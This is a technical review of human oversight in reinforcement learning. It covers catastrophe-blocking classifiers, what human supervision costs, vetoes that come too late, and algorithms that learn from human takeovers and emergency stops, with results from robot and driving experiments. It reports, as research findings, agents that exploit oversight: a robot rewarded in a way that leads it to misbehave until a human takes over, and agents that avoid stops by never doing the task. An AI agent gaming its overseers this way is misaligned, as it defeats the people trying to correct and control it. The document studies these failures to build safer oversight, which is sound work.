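*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described agents that periodically return to catastrophic states after forgetting about them. Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of a catastrophe in the near future, and used its prediction as a penalty in Q-learning. The Blocker also stores knowledge of danger outside the agent's policy, but it prevents dangerous actions instead of discouraging them.

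More recent work has found that agents can also forget safe behaviour when the task changes. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) reports that agents trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) forgot more than agents trained by a method designed to preserve old skills. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), CPO's safety violations spiked when researchers switched a simulated robot from operating a faucet to pressing a button. A variant with protection against forgetting kept to its constraints, though it apparently performed less well on the task.

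### When the Blocker met unfamiliar situations

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well for most of the training run, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger. In this game, dying at the right moment can earn extra points, so training reinforced any fatal behaviour that the Blocker let through. Good results on held-out examples from the first few hours are weak evidence of how well a Blocker will handle an agent that keeps changing.

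The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. It is a little worrying that the overseers made mistakes that mattered even though they had designed the experiment and slowed the game down. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

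### How much human time it takes

The human's total time is the time she spends on each observation multiplied by the number of observations. Saunders and colleagues write this as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations she sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

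The figure was this low because an untrained agent constantly attempts catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the human had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, she would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or almost a year of eight-hour days. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer.

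Human oversight also takes longer when the dangers are hard to reach. The researchers estimated that an agent playing the game Montezuma's Revenge might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about two and a half years to watch it.

Requiring high reliability also raises N. If a Blocker catches all 120 new catastrophes in a test, this shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 2.5% of catastrophes of that kind. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 catastrophes with no misses, and collecting these at Pong's early rate would take roughly 110 hours.

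Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to more complex environments, and proposed six remedies. Researchers could build Blockers that need less data or agents that learn from less data. They could seek out catastrophes, call on the human only when necessary, or ask her to explain her decisions. Finally, they could use model-based RL, in which the agent learns to predict the results of its actions.

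### Why a veto can come too late

The catastrophes chosen in all three games are *locally avoidable*, meaning that the agent can escape them by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. By contrast, when the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to avoid losing the point, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

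Momentum can also make a catastrophe unavoidable before the human blocks an action. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm is moving towards a glass at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If the human takes 0.3 seconds to react, the arm travels another 0.3 metres first. Once the gripper is 10 centimetres away, no replacement action can save the glass.

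Control theorists have a precise way to describe this, which Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, apply to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative when something has gone wrong and zero or positive otherwise. Leaving out discounting, the safety value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies π of (min over times t of ℓ(s_t)), starting from s.

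The minimum gives the lowest value of ℓ during a run, and the maximum gives the highest such value that any policy can achieve. If V(s) is negative, every policy leads to a violation, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A last-moment veto in effect checks whether ℓ is about to turn negative, but a reliable veto has to check V. For locally avoidable catastrophes the two checks are equivalent, because an escape exists until the last moment.

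*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) shows the difference with two versions of a simple game in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck's top speed is 0.025 in both versions. In the first, it can change speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop immediately. In the second, it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. HIRL prevented catastrophes in the first version but failed to do so in the second and in three simulated robot tasks.

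Xu and colleagues added a learned model of the environment. Before each action, their system predicts several steps ahead and runs the Blocker on the predicted states. If the Blocker detects a catastrophe, a planner chooses a safer action. This brought catastrophes close to zero in both puck games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HIRL, because the training labels marked only the obstacle as unsafe and so included no examples of braking too late. A human could have labelled those too, but only by judging the stopping distance in every state.

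Saunders and colleagues hoped that a model-based RL agent with a good model might recognise catastrophes that nobody had tried, much as chemists know to avoid some substances to which no human has been exposed. The system of Xu and colleagues still needs labelled catastrophes and uses its model only to predict them. *AnySafe* (2025) goes further by letting a user specify at run time, with an image, what a robot must avoid.

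All such systems depend on the model's predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic model may predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay interventions when they are most needed. Models that compress camera images can also lose the difference between safe and unsafe states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs. The one with a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

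A correct warning is useful only if there is still time to act and the replacement action works. In a cart-pole task in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), all the remaining mistakes happened after the system had detected the danger and switched to its safety policy. *RESCUE* (2026) examines 66 failed runs of a robot policy and finds a point from which a scripted recovery would have met the researchers' criterion in only 33. In *Body and Soul* (2026), where a general-purpose AI model supervises a robot, one audit covered 35 failed skill attempts that had led to an intervention, and only 11 recovered.

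### Blockers that need fewer labels

Researchers have made the most progress on reducing the number of labels. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, ask a person to watch a robot and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe. Their system records the state at which she stopped it and treats this as an error. It then works as follows:

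1. For each of the N recorded errors, measure the distance to the nearest other error.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε and take the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 25 errors and ε = 0.2, this is the 21st.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the robot comes within that distance of any recorded error.

If future errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the alarm misses at most a fraction ε of them on average, because a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A refined version also uses the distance to known safe states, which reduces false alarms.

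In one test, a person watched videos of 200 simulated drone flights and stopped 45 of them. This took 200 judgements, compared with about 20,000 in Pong. In another test, a system that had learned from 25 crashes reduced a drone controller's crash rate from 52% to 14% of flights. Its alarms triggered a backup controller, which steered towards earlier safe flights.

With N errors, however, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), which is 3.8% for 25 errors. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a thousand would require 999 errors. The miss rate also rises when a type of failure is missing from the data, and changing the robot's behaviour can be enough to cause this. When Feldman and colleagues simply forbade their controller to enter the suspect region, crashes shifted to the corners of the obstacles and the drone still crashed in 32% of flights. An RL agent's behaviour changes throughout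 training, so the problem with the Road Runner Blocker remains.

Some detectors need no examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describe systems that learn from successful runs and raise an alarm when a new run departs from them. This reduces N to zero, but it can cause false alarms because unfamiliar situations are often harmless. Feldman and colleagues tested an alarm based only on safe flights, and it performed poorly because drones that started in new positions set it off.

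Other researchers use one label for a whole run. *TraCeS* (2025) describes how to learn from such labels which step broke a constraint. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to score each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. They then fit two parameters so that the scores match each run's safe-or-unsafe label. Across five environments, robots trained this way had 57% lower safety costs on average than robots trained with SafeVLA, an earlier method, and completed more tasks. But the scores are used only in training. The finished robot runs without a Blocker, so it can still violate constraints.

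Scores like these may also measure something other than danger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined a safety score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption. In a racing simulation, the score appeared to predict collisions, falling about 20 steps beforehand, but the fall was large when obstacles were far away (1.37 standard deviations) and small and uncertain when they were near (0.34). Negating the captions that described safe driving made almost no difference.

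Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how closely a frame resembled a racing car on a track. A car veering off course no longer looks like that, even before it hits anything. They did not test Tayal and Nambi's method, which does check its scores against real outcomes, but fitting two parameters cannot correct a score that depends on the wrong feature of the image.

### Finding dangers sooner and describing them

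Seeking out catastrophes lowers ρ. Xu and colleagues sometimes started their agents near obstacles and withheld the penalties that would have taught them to stay away. The human spent about 0.1 seconds on each label, which took three hours in total for the simpler tasks and five for a walking robot. Seeking out catastrophes is acceptable in simulation, or when a reliable human blocks every attempt, but it would be a poor way to train a physical robot around fragile objects such as wine glasses.

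The same idea helps when researchers improve the robot's policy directly. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a navigation system whose failure rate fell from 46% to 18% after researchers collected extra demonstrations in the places where it tended to fail. Collecting the same number of demonstrations uniformly lowered the rate only to 34%. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), 15% of a simulated humanoid's practice restarts begin at or shortly before the points where its deployed policy fails.

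Explanations could reduce the number of examples needed, since one sentence may cover thousands of frames. Recent systems mostly let people state a rule in advance. *From Words to Safety* (2025) gives the example of a homeowner who tells a robot vacuum not to go under a standing desk. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a single filter that takes a written description of what to avoid. But a rule written in advance covers only dangers that someone foresaw. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) comes closer to the original proposal, because its system adds written rules to a store after a reviewer validates the feedback behind them.

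Making agents learn faster has a less certain effect. Saunders and colleagues warned that it could increase the human's work, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes gives the Blocker few examples of them. Later robotics research cut the human intervention rate across five tasks from 54.03% with HIL-SERL to 0.77% with *UniIntervene++*. This rate measures how much the operator steers, whereas C measures how long she watches. The agent that intervenes in her place learns from task rewards and a penalty for giving help, with no separate signal for danger, so she may still have to watch the robot even if she rarely touches the controls. Calling her only when she is needed would save that time, but Saunders and colleagues point out that the program that decides when to call her must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

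## Learning from takeovers: what an intervention tells the agent

A Blocker learns only one thing from a veto, namely whether to refuse similar actions in future. A takeover contains more information. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a wine glass towards the dishwasher too fast. The expert takes the controls two steps before the glass would hit the open door, steers around it and lets go. A log of this episode can include the action the robot proposed, the moment she stepped in, what she did instead and the moment she handed back control. Researchers have read such logs in four ways:

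| Reading | What the robot learns | What the expert must be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Near the door, steer as she did | Steering |
| Penalty | Avoid whatever led to the takeover | Noticing trouble in time |
| Preference | Near the door, her action was better than the robot's | Acting better than the robot |
| Constraint | Stay close to her corrections where they agree, and pursue reward elsewhere | Being consistent where precision matters |

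How an algorithm interprets a takeover affects what the log must contain. To imitate the expert, it needs only the executed actions, but to learn a preference it also needs the action the expert overrode. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording both, along with the expert's purpose, because pulling a robot arm back from danger teaches something different from showing it how to finish a task.

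### Imitating the correction

The simplest way to copy an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict her actions in the states she visited. A mistake can take the policy into a state she never visited, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if each step costs between 0 and 1 and the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed hers by up to T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this excess can reach 10, even though the policy would make only 0.1 mistakes on average if it stayed in her states.

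Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the policy on the states that the *robot* visits. It looks for the policy π that minimises

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the states that π itself visits,

where ℓ measures disagreement with the expert. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy. The expert may choose some of the actions.
2. She labels every state it visited with the action she would have taken.
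3. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.

After enough rounds, the excess cost of the best policy found is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average loss that any single policy could have achieved over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If she can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But if the robot has smashed the glass or fallen down the stairs, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T², as it does for behavioural cloning. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

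DAgger also asks a lot of a human. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task with 20 control steps per second needs 600 labels per run. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add that people choose actions poorly when they cannot feel the effect of their own controls, and that a half-trained policy is driving in the meantime. In their human-gated version, the expert decides who is in control:

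π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

The gate g(x) is 1 when the human expert judges the state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. Her policy is π_H, and the robot's is π_N, which receives only an observation o of the state. The algorithm trains only on the steps where g = 1. Kelly and colleagues say the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and respond quickly, since the expert's reactions are the only protection during training.

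Throwing away the robot's own steps has a cost too. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the policy may then change so much between rounds that it makes new kinds of mistakes. Their intervention-weighted regression keeps both kinds of data and minimises

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

with equal numbers of samples from the human's steps (I) and the robot's (R). If the log contains 1,000 human steps and 9,000 robot steps, each human step counts nine times as much. The reason for this weighting is that people tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where small errors ruin the task. The other term trains the robot to imitate itself wherever nobody intervened. This treats her silence as approval, even for the steps just before a takeover that may have caused the problem.

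All these methods assume that the expert's actions are close to the best possible, because a robot that copies her cannot do better than she does. Real corrections often fall short of this, as *Q-OIL* (2026) found in about 40,000 steps of human intervention. A correction can also be sensible when she makes it but a bad lesson for the robot. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

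### Penalising what led to the takeover

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) avoids this by learning from *when* the expert steps in. If she intervenes at step t, the algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the robot's action at step t − 1. Every other step gets 0, and there is no task reward. An ordinary RL algorithm then learns to maximise the total reward. If she then steers for a few steps, the algorithm stores them as experience without assuming that her actions were good.

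This requires her to recognise bad actions, which is often easier than performing good ones. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues represent her judgement by a value function Q_ref, separate from the policy π_exp that she uses to act. She intervenes with probability β, typically 0.95, whenever

Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. A small δ means that she intervenes even over slight errors.

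The researchers compared RLIF with DAgger and HG-DAgger on three simulated tasks: rotating a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs, and hopping. The table shows success rates in per cent for the pen task and scores for the other two, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. Each task has one strong and one weak simulated expert.

| Task and expert's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
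|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's performance dropped only slightly when the expert was poor at walking or hopping, and it far outperformed the expert in both tasks. The timing of interventions mattered a great deal, as RLIF's score fell from 103 to 19 when the weak walking expert intervened at random moments.

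These experts had good judgement even when their actions were bad. In another test, the researchers trained Q_ref on data from weaker policies. With the weak walking expert, the score fell from 103 to 67 when the data came from a policy at the 60% level, and to 34 at the 10% level. RLIF therefore still depends on the expert's judgement. In a test with a human operator, a robot arm learned from the interventions to insert a peg, reaching a 100% success rate after about 20 minutes.

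Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

V* − V^π ≤ min(V* − V^ref, V* − V^exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V^ref is the value of the reference policy behind the expert's judgement, V^exp is the value of the expert's own policy, and ε reflects how often the learned policy's actions differ from theirs. The paper's bound for DAgger has V* − V^exp in place of the minimum, and the paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But a lower upper bound does not prove that an algorithm performs better.

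The proof also assumes a different expert from the one in the experiments. In the proof, she intervenes whenever the robot's action is clearly worse than the *reference policy's*. In the experiments, she compares it only with what she would do herself. Suppose there is one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 0 per step, with γ = 0.9. The expert judges actions perfectly but always takes the one that earns 0. If the robot takes it too, it does no worse than she would, so she has no reason to intervene. The robot's discounted return is then 0 instead of 10, whereas with δ = 0.1 the theorem allows a shortfall of at most 1. The weak experts in the simulations presumably still acted better than the robot in enough states to avoid this problem.

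### Preferring the human's action

A takeover also gives a direct comparison. In the same state, the robot wanted to do one thing and the expert did another. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, write this comparison straight into the Q-function. For each step of a takeover, the algorithm pushes the value of the human's action a_h towards +1 and that of the robot's action a_n towards −1 by minimising

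(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

Ordinary Q-learning with a reward of 0 then spreads these values to other states. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a state worth 1 is worth 0.9, and the action before it is worth 0.81.

A seemingly simpler method, giving a *reward* of +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the robot's, encourages the robot to misbehave until the human takes over. Q-learning updates an action's value using the state that followed it. The robot's overridden action never reached the environment, so no state followed it and the −1 can't be used. Only the +1 remains, and with γ = 0.9, a permanent takeover would be worth 10. When Peng and colleagues tried this method, the robot learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

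Even the corrected method may not teach the robot to avoid states where the expert has to take over. Such a state has a high value as long as the robot then does what the expert did, so the robot's Q-values may favour heading towards the dishwasher door and then swerving. RLIF would penalise heading towards the door.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend the comparison to states the robot has not yet reached. Their system predicts what will happen if the robot keeps repeating its proposed action, and shows the expert the predicted path. If she steps in, the algorithm assumes that she would prefer her action a⁺ to the robot's action a⁻ now and in each of the next L predicted states. For each of these states, it adds the loss

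−log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s)),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the preference counts. A second loss imitates her actual actions. With β = 1, the σ term is simply π(a⁺|s) divided by π(a⁺|s) + π(a⁻|s). If the robot would choose her action with probability 0.2 and its own with probability 0.6, the term is 0.25, and training pushes it towards 1.

A large L covers more of the dangerous states ahead, but her correction may not suit them. For example, steering gently left works when the glass is 30 centimetres from the door but fails when it is 3 centimetres away. The paper's bound on the gap between her policy and the robot's has one term for states missing from the data and another for wrong labels. In a driving simulator, performance peaked at L = 4.

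A preference in principle requires only that the expert's action be better than the robot's, but in practice both methods require more. A target of +1 places her action at the top of the scale, and Cai and colleagues say they assume she always knows and demonstrates the optimal correction.

### Treating corrections as a constraint

In *BEE*, human corrections limit how far a robot may stray while it pursues a task reward. A large pre-trained model proposes each action and a small policy adjusts it. A further network, trained on past takeovers, predicts how the operator would correct the proposal and how much her corrections vary in each dimension of the action. If a is the robot's action, â is the predicted corrected action and σᵢ is the standard deviation in dimension i of D, the policy must satisfy

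(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ ε.

Suppose an operator correcting a gripper chooses heights with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and sideways positions with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. An error of 3 millimetres adds 9 to the sum if it is in height but only 0.09 if it is sideways. With ε = 1 and the height exactly right, the robot could move up to 14 millimetres sideways in search of a better grip. An earlier method, SiLRI, sets a single bound for each state, so it cannot distinguish between the two directions.

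The algorithm enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, as in a constrained MDP, but it limits distance from the operator's corrections rather than harm. The operator can be imprecise where precision doesn't matter. But if she keeps making the same mistake, her corrections will vary little, and the constraint will hold the robot close to it.

### Interventions as geometry

An intervention can also constrain the robot when the expert doesn't demonstrate what to do. Her emergency stop ends the run, and the robot must learn to behave so that she never presses it. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used such stops to shorten training for agents that also received a task reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, ask what an agent can learn from stops alone.

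Their analysis describes a policy π by how often it does what, using the state-action visitation distribution

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The quantity d(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by its reward r(s, a) and summing gives ⟨d, r⟩, which is 1 − γ times the policy's ordinary value.

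Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the expert presses the stop when the agent takes a in s. The intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a).

This is a linear function of d. If one distribution is the average of two others, its intervention rate is the average of theirs.

With finitely many states and actions, the distributions that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side. The policies with the fewest interventions therefore make up a face, which Pronovost and colleagues call the minimal-intervention face. If the expert stops every action that differs from those of the best deterministic policy, the face is the one corner that represents this policy. If she only stops one bad action in one state, the face can contain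 a wide range of policies.

The *informativeness* of her interventions depends on how much the true reward r* can vary within the face:

gap = max ⟨d − d′, r*⟩, over all d and d′ in the minimal-intervention face.

A small gap means the expert's interventions are informative. If the gap is 0.01, any policy that minimises interventions earns within 0.01 of the best policy on the face. A better policy may exist off the face if the expert also stops good actions.

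### A lander that never lands

A spacecraft starts in the air and at each step can hover, descend slowly or descend fast. After a slow descent it has landed, and it earns 1 on every step from then on. After a fast descent it has crashed and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, landing at once gives ⟨d, r⟩ = 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which corresponds to an ordinary value of 9.

| Policy | Share of discounted time | Reward | Intervention rate if only fast descent triggers a stop | Intervention rate if everything but slow descent triggers a stop |
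|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover for ever | Hovering 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Descend slowly at once | Descending 0.1, landed 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Descend fast at once | Descending 0.1, crashed 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The polytope is a triangle with these three policies at its corners. If only fast descent triggers a stop, hovering forever and landing at once both avoid stops, and the minimal-intervention face is the edge between them. Other policies lie along this edge, such as one that hovers but begins a slow descent with probability 0.1 at each step, which has a reward of 0.47. The gap is 0.9, the largest possible in this task, so an agent that has learned to avoid every stop may still never land.

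If any action in the air except slow descent triggers a stop, only landing at once has an intervention rate of 0, so the face shrinks to that corner and the gap is 0. RLIF works well in such cases because avoiding interventions amounts to doing the task. Its simulated experts were close to this extreme, since they usually stepped in whenever the robot's action was noticeably worse than their own, while a person who intervenes only to prevent accidents is closer to the other extreme.

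### Using a prior policy to choose

When the face contains more than one distribution, the agent needs some way to choose among them. No fixed rule always works. Pronovost and colleagues prove that for any choice, some reward function makes a different point on the face better. The choice must therefore draw on other information about the task. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), takes it from a prior policy π₀, which engineers might obtain by cloning demonstrations. RIFT maximises

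E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and ω sets its weight. When ω is close to 0, avoiding stops takes priority, and closeness to the prior is used to choose between policies that avoid them equally well.

Pronovost and colleagues analyze the case where some policy avoids stops completely. They remove every action that such a policy could never take, including actions that don't trigger a stop themselves but make a later one unavoidable, as when a robot arm moves too fast to halt before it hits a glass. They show that, as ω approaches 0, RIFT behaves like an RL agent in the remaining MDP with a bonus for randomness and a reward of log π₀(a|s), which is higher for actions that are more likely under the prior. In the same analysis, RLIF has the randomness bonus but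 a reward of zero, so its reward doesn't favor landing over hovering.

Suppose the lander's prior policy descends slowly with probability 0.6, descends fast with probability 0.3 and hovers with probability 0.1. Its reward is 0.59 because it crashes about a third of the time. If only fast descent triggers a stop, RIFT with a tiny ω removes the fast descents. The new policy descends slowly about 90% of the time and hovers otherwise, which raises the reward to 0.89.

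The paper's improvement theorem, however, guarantees a lower intervention rate, not a higher reward. The new policy's intervention rate will be lower than the prior's, unless the prior's was already as low as possible. If a nervous supervisor stopped every descent, the lander could avoid interventions only by hovering forever, so RIFT would cut its reward from 0.59 to 0 while still fulfilling the guarantee. Fewer interventions mean a better policy only if the expert mostly stops behaviour that is bad for the task.

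The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum among all stochastic policies, which a neural network may not do. The result about log π₀ requires an intervention-free policy to exist, though the theorem does not. RLIF lacks even the guarantee about interventions, because a large enough bonus for randomness can raise the intervention rate.

RIFT gives each step a reward of −1 if the expert pressed the stop and 0 otherwise. It then uses residual Q-learning, which treats the prior policy π₀ as optimal for some unknown reward and adds the new reward to that one. Although a stop ends the run, the algorithm must not treat it as the end of the task, because the agent would then lose all the reward it would have earned later, which acts as a further penalty. In one test, the researchers set the penalty for stops to zero, so the policy should have stayed close to the prior. But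 the algorithm treated stops as the end of the task, so the lander learned to avoid them anyway and its success rate collapsed.

### How RIFT compares with RLIF

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander, a running robot and a walking robot. A program with the optimal policy acted as the expert and stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. RIFT's advantage was largest when the threshold was high, so that stops gave little information about the task, and when the prior policy was good.

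They also made the lander's expert less reliable. The table gives the share of runs that ended in success:

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stop comes 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stop comes 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Expert misses 99% of the steps that should trigger a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| False alarms in 80% of runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| False alarms in 99% of runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

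Delays hurt RLIF because the penalty falls on an action that had little to do with the problem. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed stops do because each false alarm ends the run before the agent can see what would have come next.

In another experiment, the expert stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF avoided stops by staying away from the ground, while RIFT landed. RIFT still landed under a stricter rule that would sometimes have stopped the optimal policy too. It took longer than the optimal policy or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But when the expert reacted only to horizontal movement, some RIFT landers crashed because she never stopped them for descending too fast.

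The comparison is stronger evidence for the value of a good prior than for a flaw in the original RLIF. The paper implements RLIF as RIFT with ω set to 0, and its expert can only stop the agent, whereas Luo and colleagues also let the expert steer after an intervention and started training with a few demonstrations. RIFT's advantage disappears without a useful prior. With a prior that had learned only from the stops and succeeded in almost half its runs, RIFT barely changed that success rate.

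No human took part in any of these experiments, and the training runs were far too long for one to supervise. Each lasted 2.5 million steps, so at the 0.8 seconds per observation that the overseers needed in Pong, a person would have to watch the lander for about 23 days without a break.

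## Takeovers in practice: robot and driving experiments

### HIL-SERL and its two memories

Much recent work on takeovers builds on HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms on real hardware. A person records some demonstrations and then watches the robot practise. When it gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the person steers it with a SpaceMouse, a small knob that moves the gripper in three dimensions.

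*UniIntervene++* describes an algorithm that stores every step of practice in a replay buffer and also stores the steps the human controls in a second buffer, which holds the demonstrations. Each training batch draws equally from the two. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the replay buffer 20,000, the algorithm samples a correction 11 times as often as a step the robot chose itself. It learns the correction's value from the rewards that followed rather than imitating it, so the policy can later find something better.

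The developers of HIL-SERL reported near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Other researchers have since used it as a baseline, including those behind *UniIntervene* (2026), a system that automates much of the operator's work. Their results for HIL-SERL vary enormously:

| Experiment | Tasks and training | HIL-SERL's success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | Five tasks on a real arm | 81% | 34% |
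| *UniIntervene++* | Five tasks on a real arm | 84% | 54% |
| *Q-OIL* | Two simulated tasks, 8,000 and 12,000 steps | Failed to learn in time | More than the other methods |
| *BEE* | One real and one simulated task, 70 and 25 practice episodes | 0% | Over 90% |

The amount of training probably explains much of this. In *BEE*, HIL-SERL started from an untrained policy and had to learn long tasks from a few dozen episodes, while the paper's own system started from a large model fine-tuned on hundreds of demonstrations.

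The human share of control also depends on more than the algorithm. The two UniIntervene papers come from the same university, and both include a whiteboard-wiping task. HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% of trials on this task in both papers, but the operator controlled 30.5% of the training steps in one and 63.1% in the other. The details of the task, the operators' habits, or both may have differed.

### Learning to drive under supervision

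Cai and colleagues recruited five university students with driving licences and gaming experience to test predictive preference learning, which extends each correction to predicted future states. Once they had completed ten successful practice runs in a row, the students supervised an agent in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. Dots on the screen showed where the car was heading over the next second. The students took over with a gamepad when the path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted.

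Each method had 10,000 steps of training, which took 12 minutes with predictive preference learning:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success in test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 49% | 46% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 52% | 23% |
| Human-AI copilot optimisation (HACO) | 63% | 11% |
| Expert intervention learning | 69% | 1% |

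The human expert reached the destination in 95% of test drives. An agent that was trained only to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving never reached it. The new method learned faster from less help, but the comparison does not include crashes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, did count crashes. Their method, H-DSAC, resembles proxy value propagation but learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. A person supervised it in MetaDrive with a steering wheel, and each collision had a cost of 1. The table compares it with other methods, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm that trained without a human:

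| Driver or method | Steps | Safety cost in training | Cost per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 97% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 | 83% |
| Proxy value propagation | 50,000 | 34 | 0.67 | 80% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 1.12 | 30% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.94 | 73% |

H-DSAC's total cost was about 250 times lower than SAC's. A factor of 20 came from shorter training and a factor of about 12 from safer driving at each step. H-DSAC still had collisions, as did the human driving alone. The small difference between H-DSAC and proxy value propagation is within the variation between runs.

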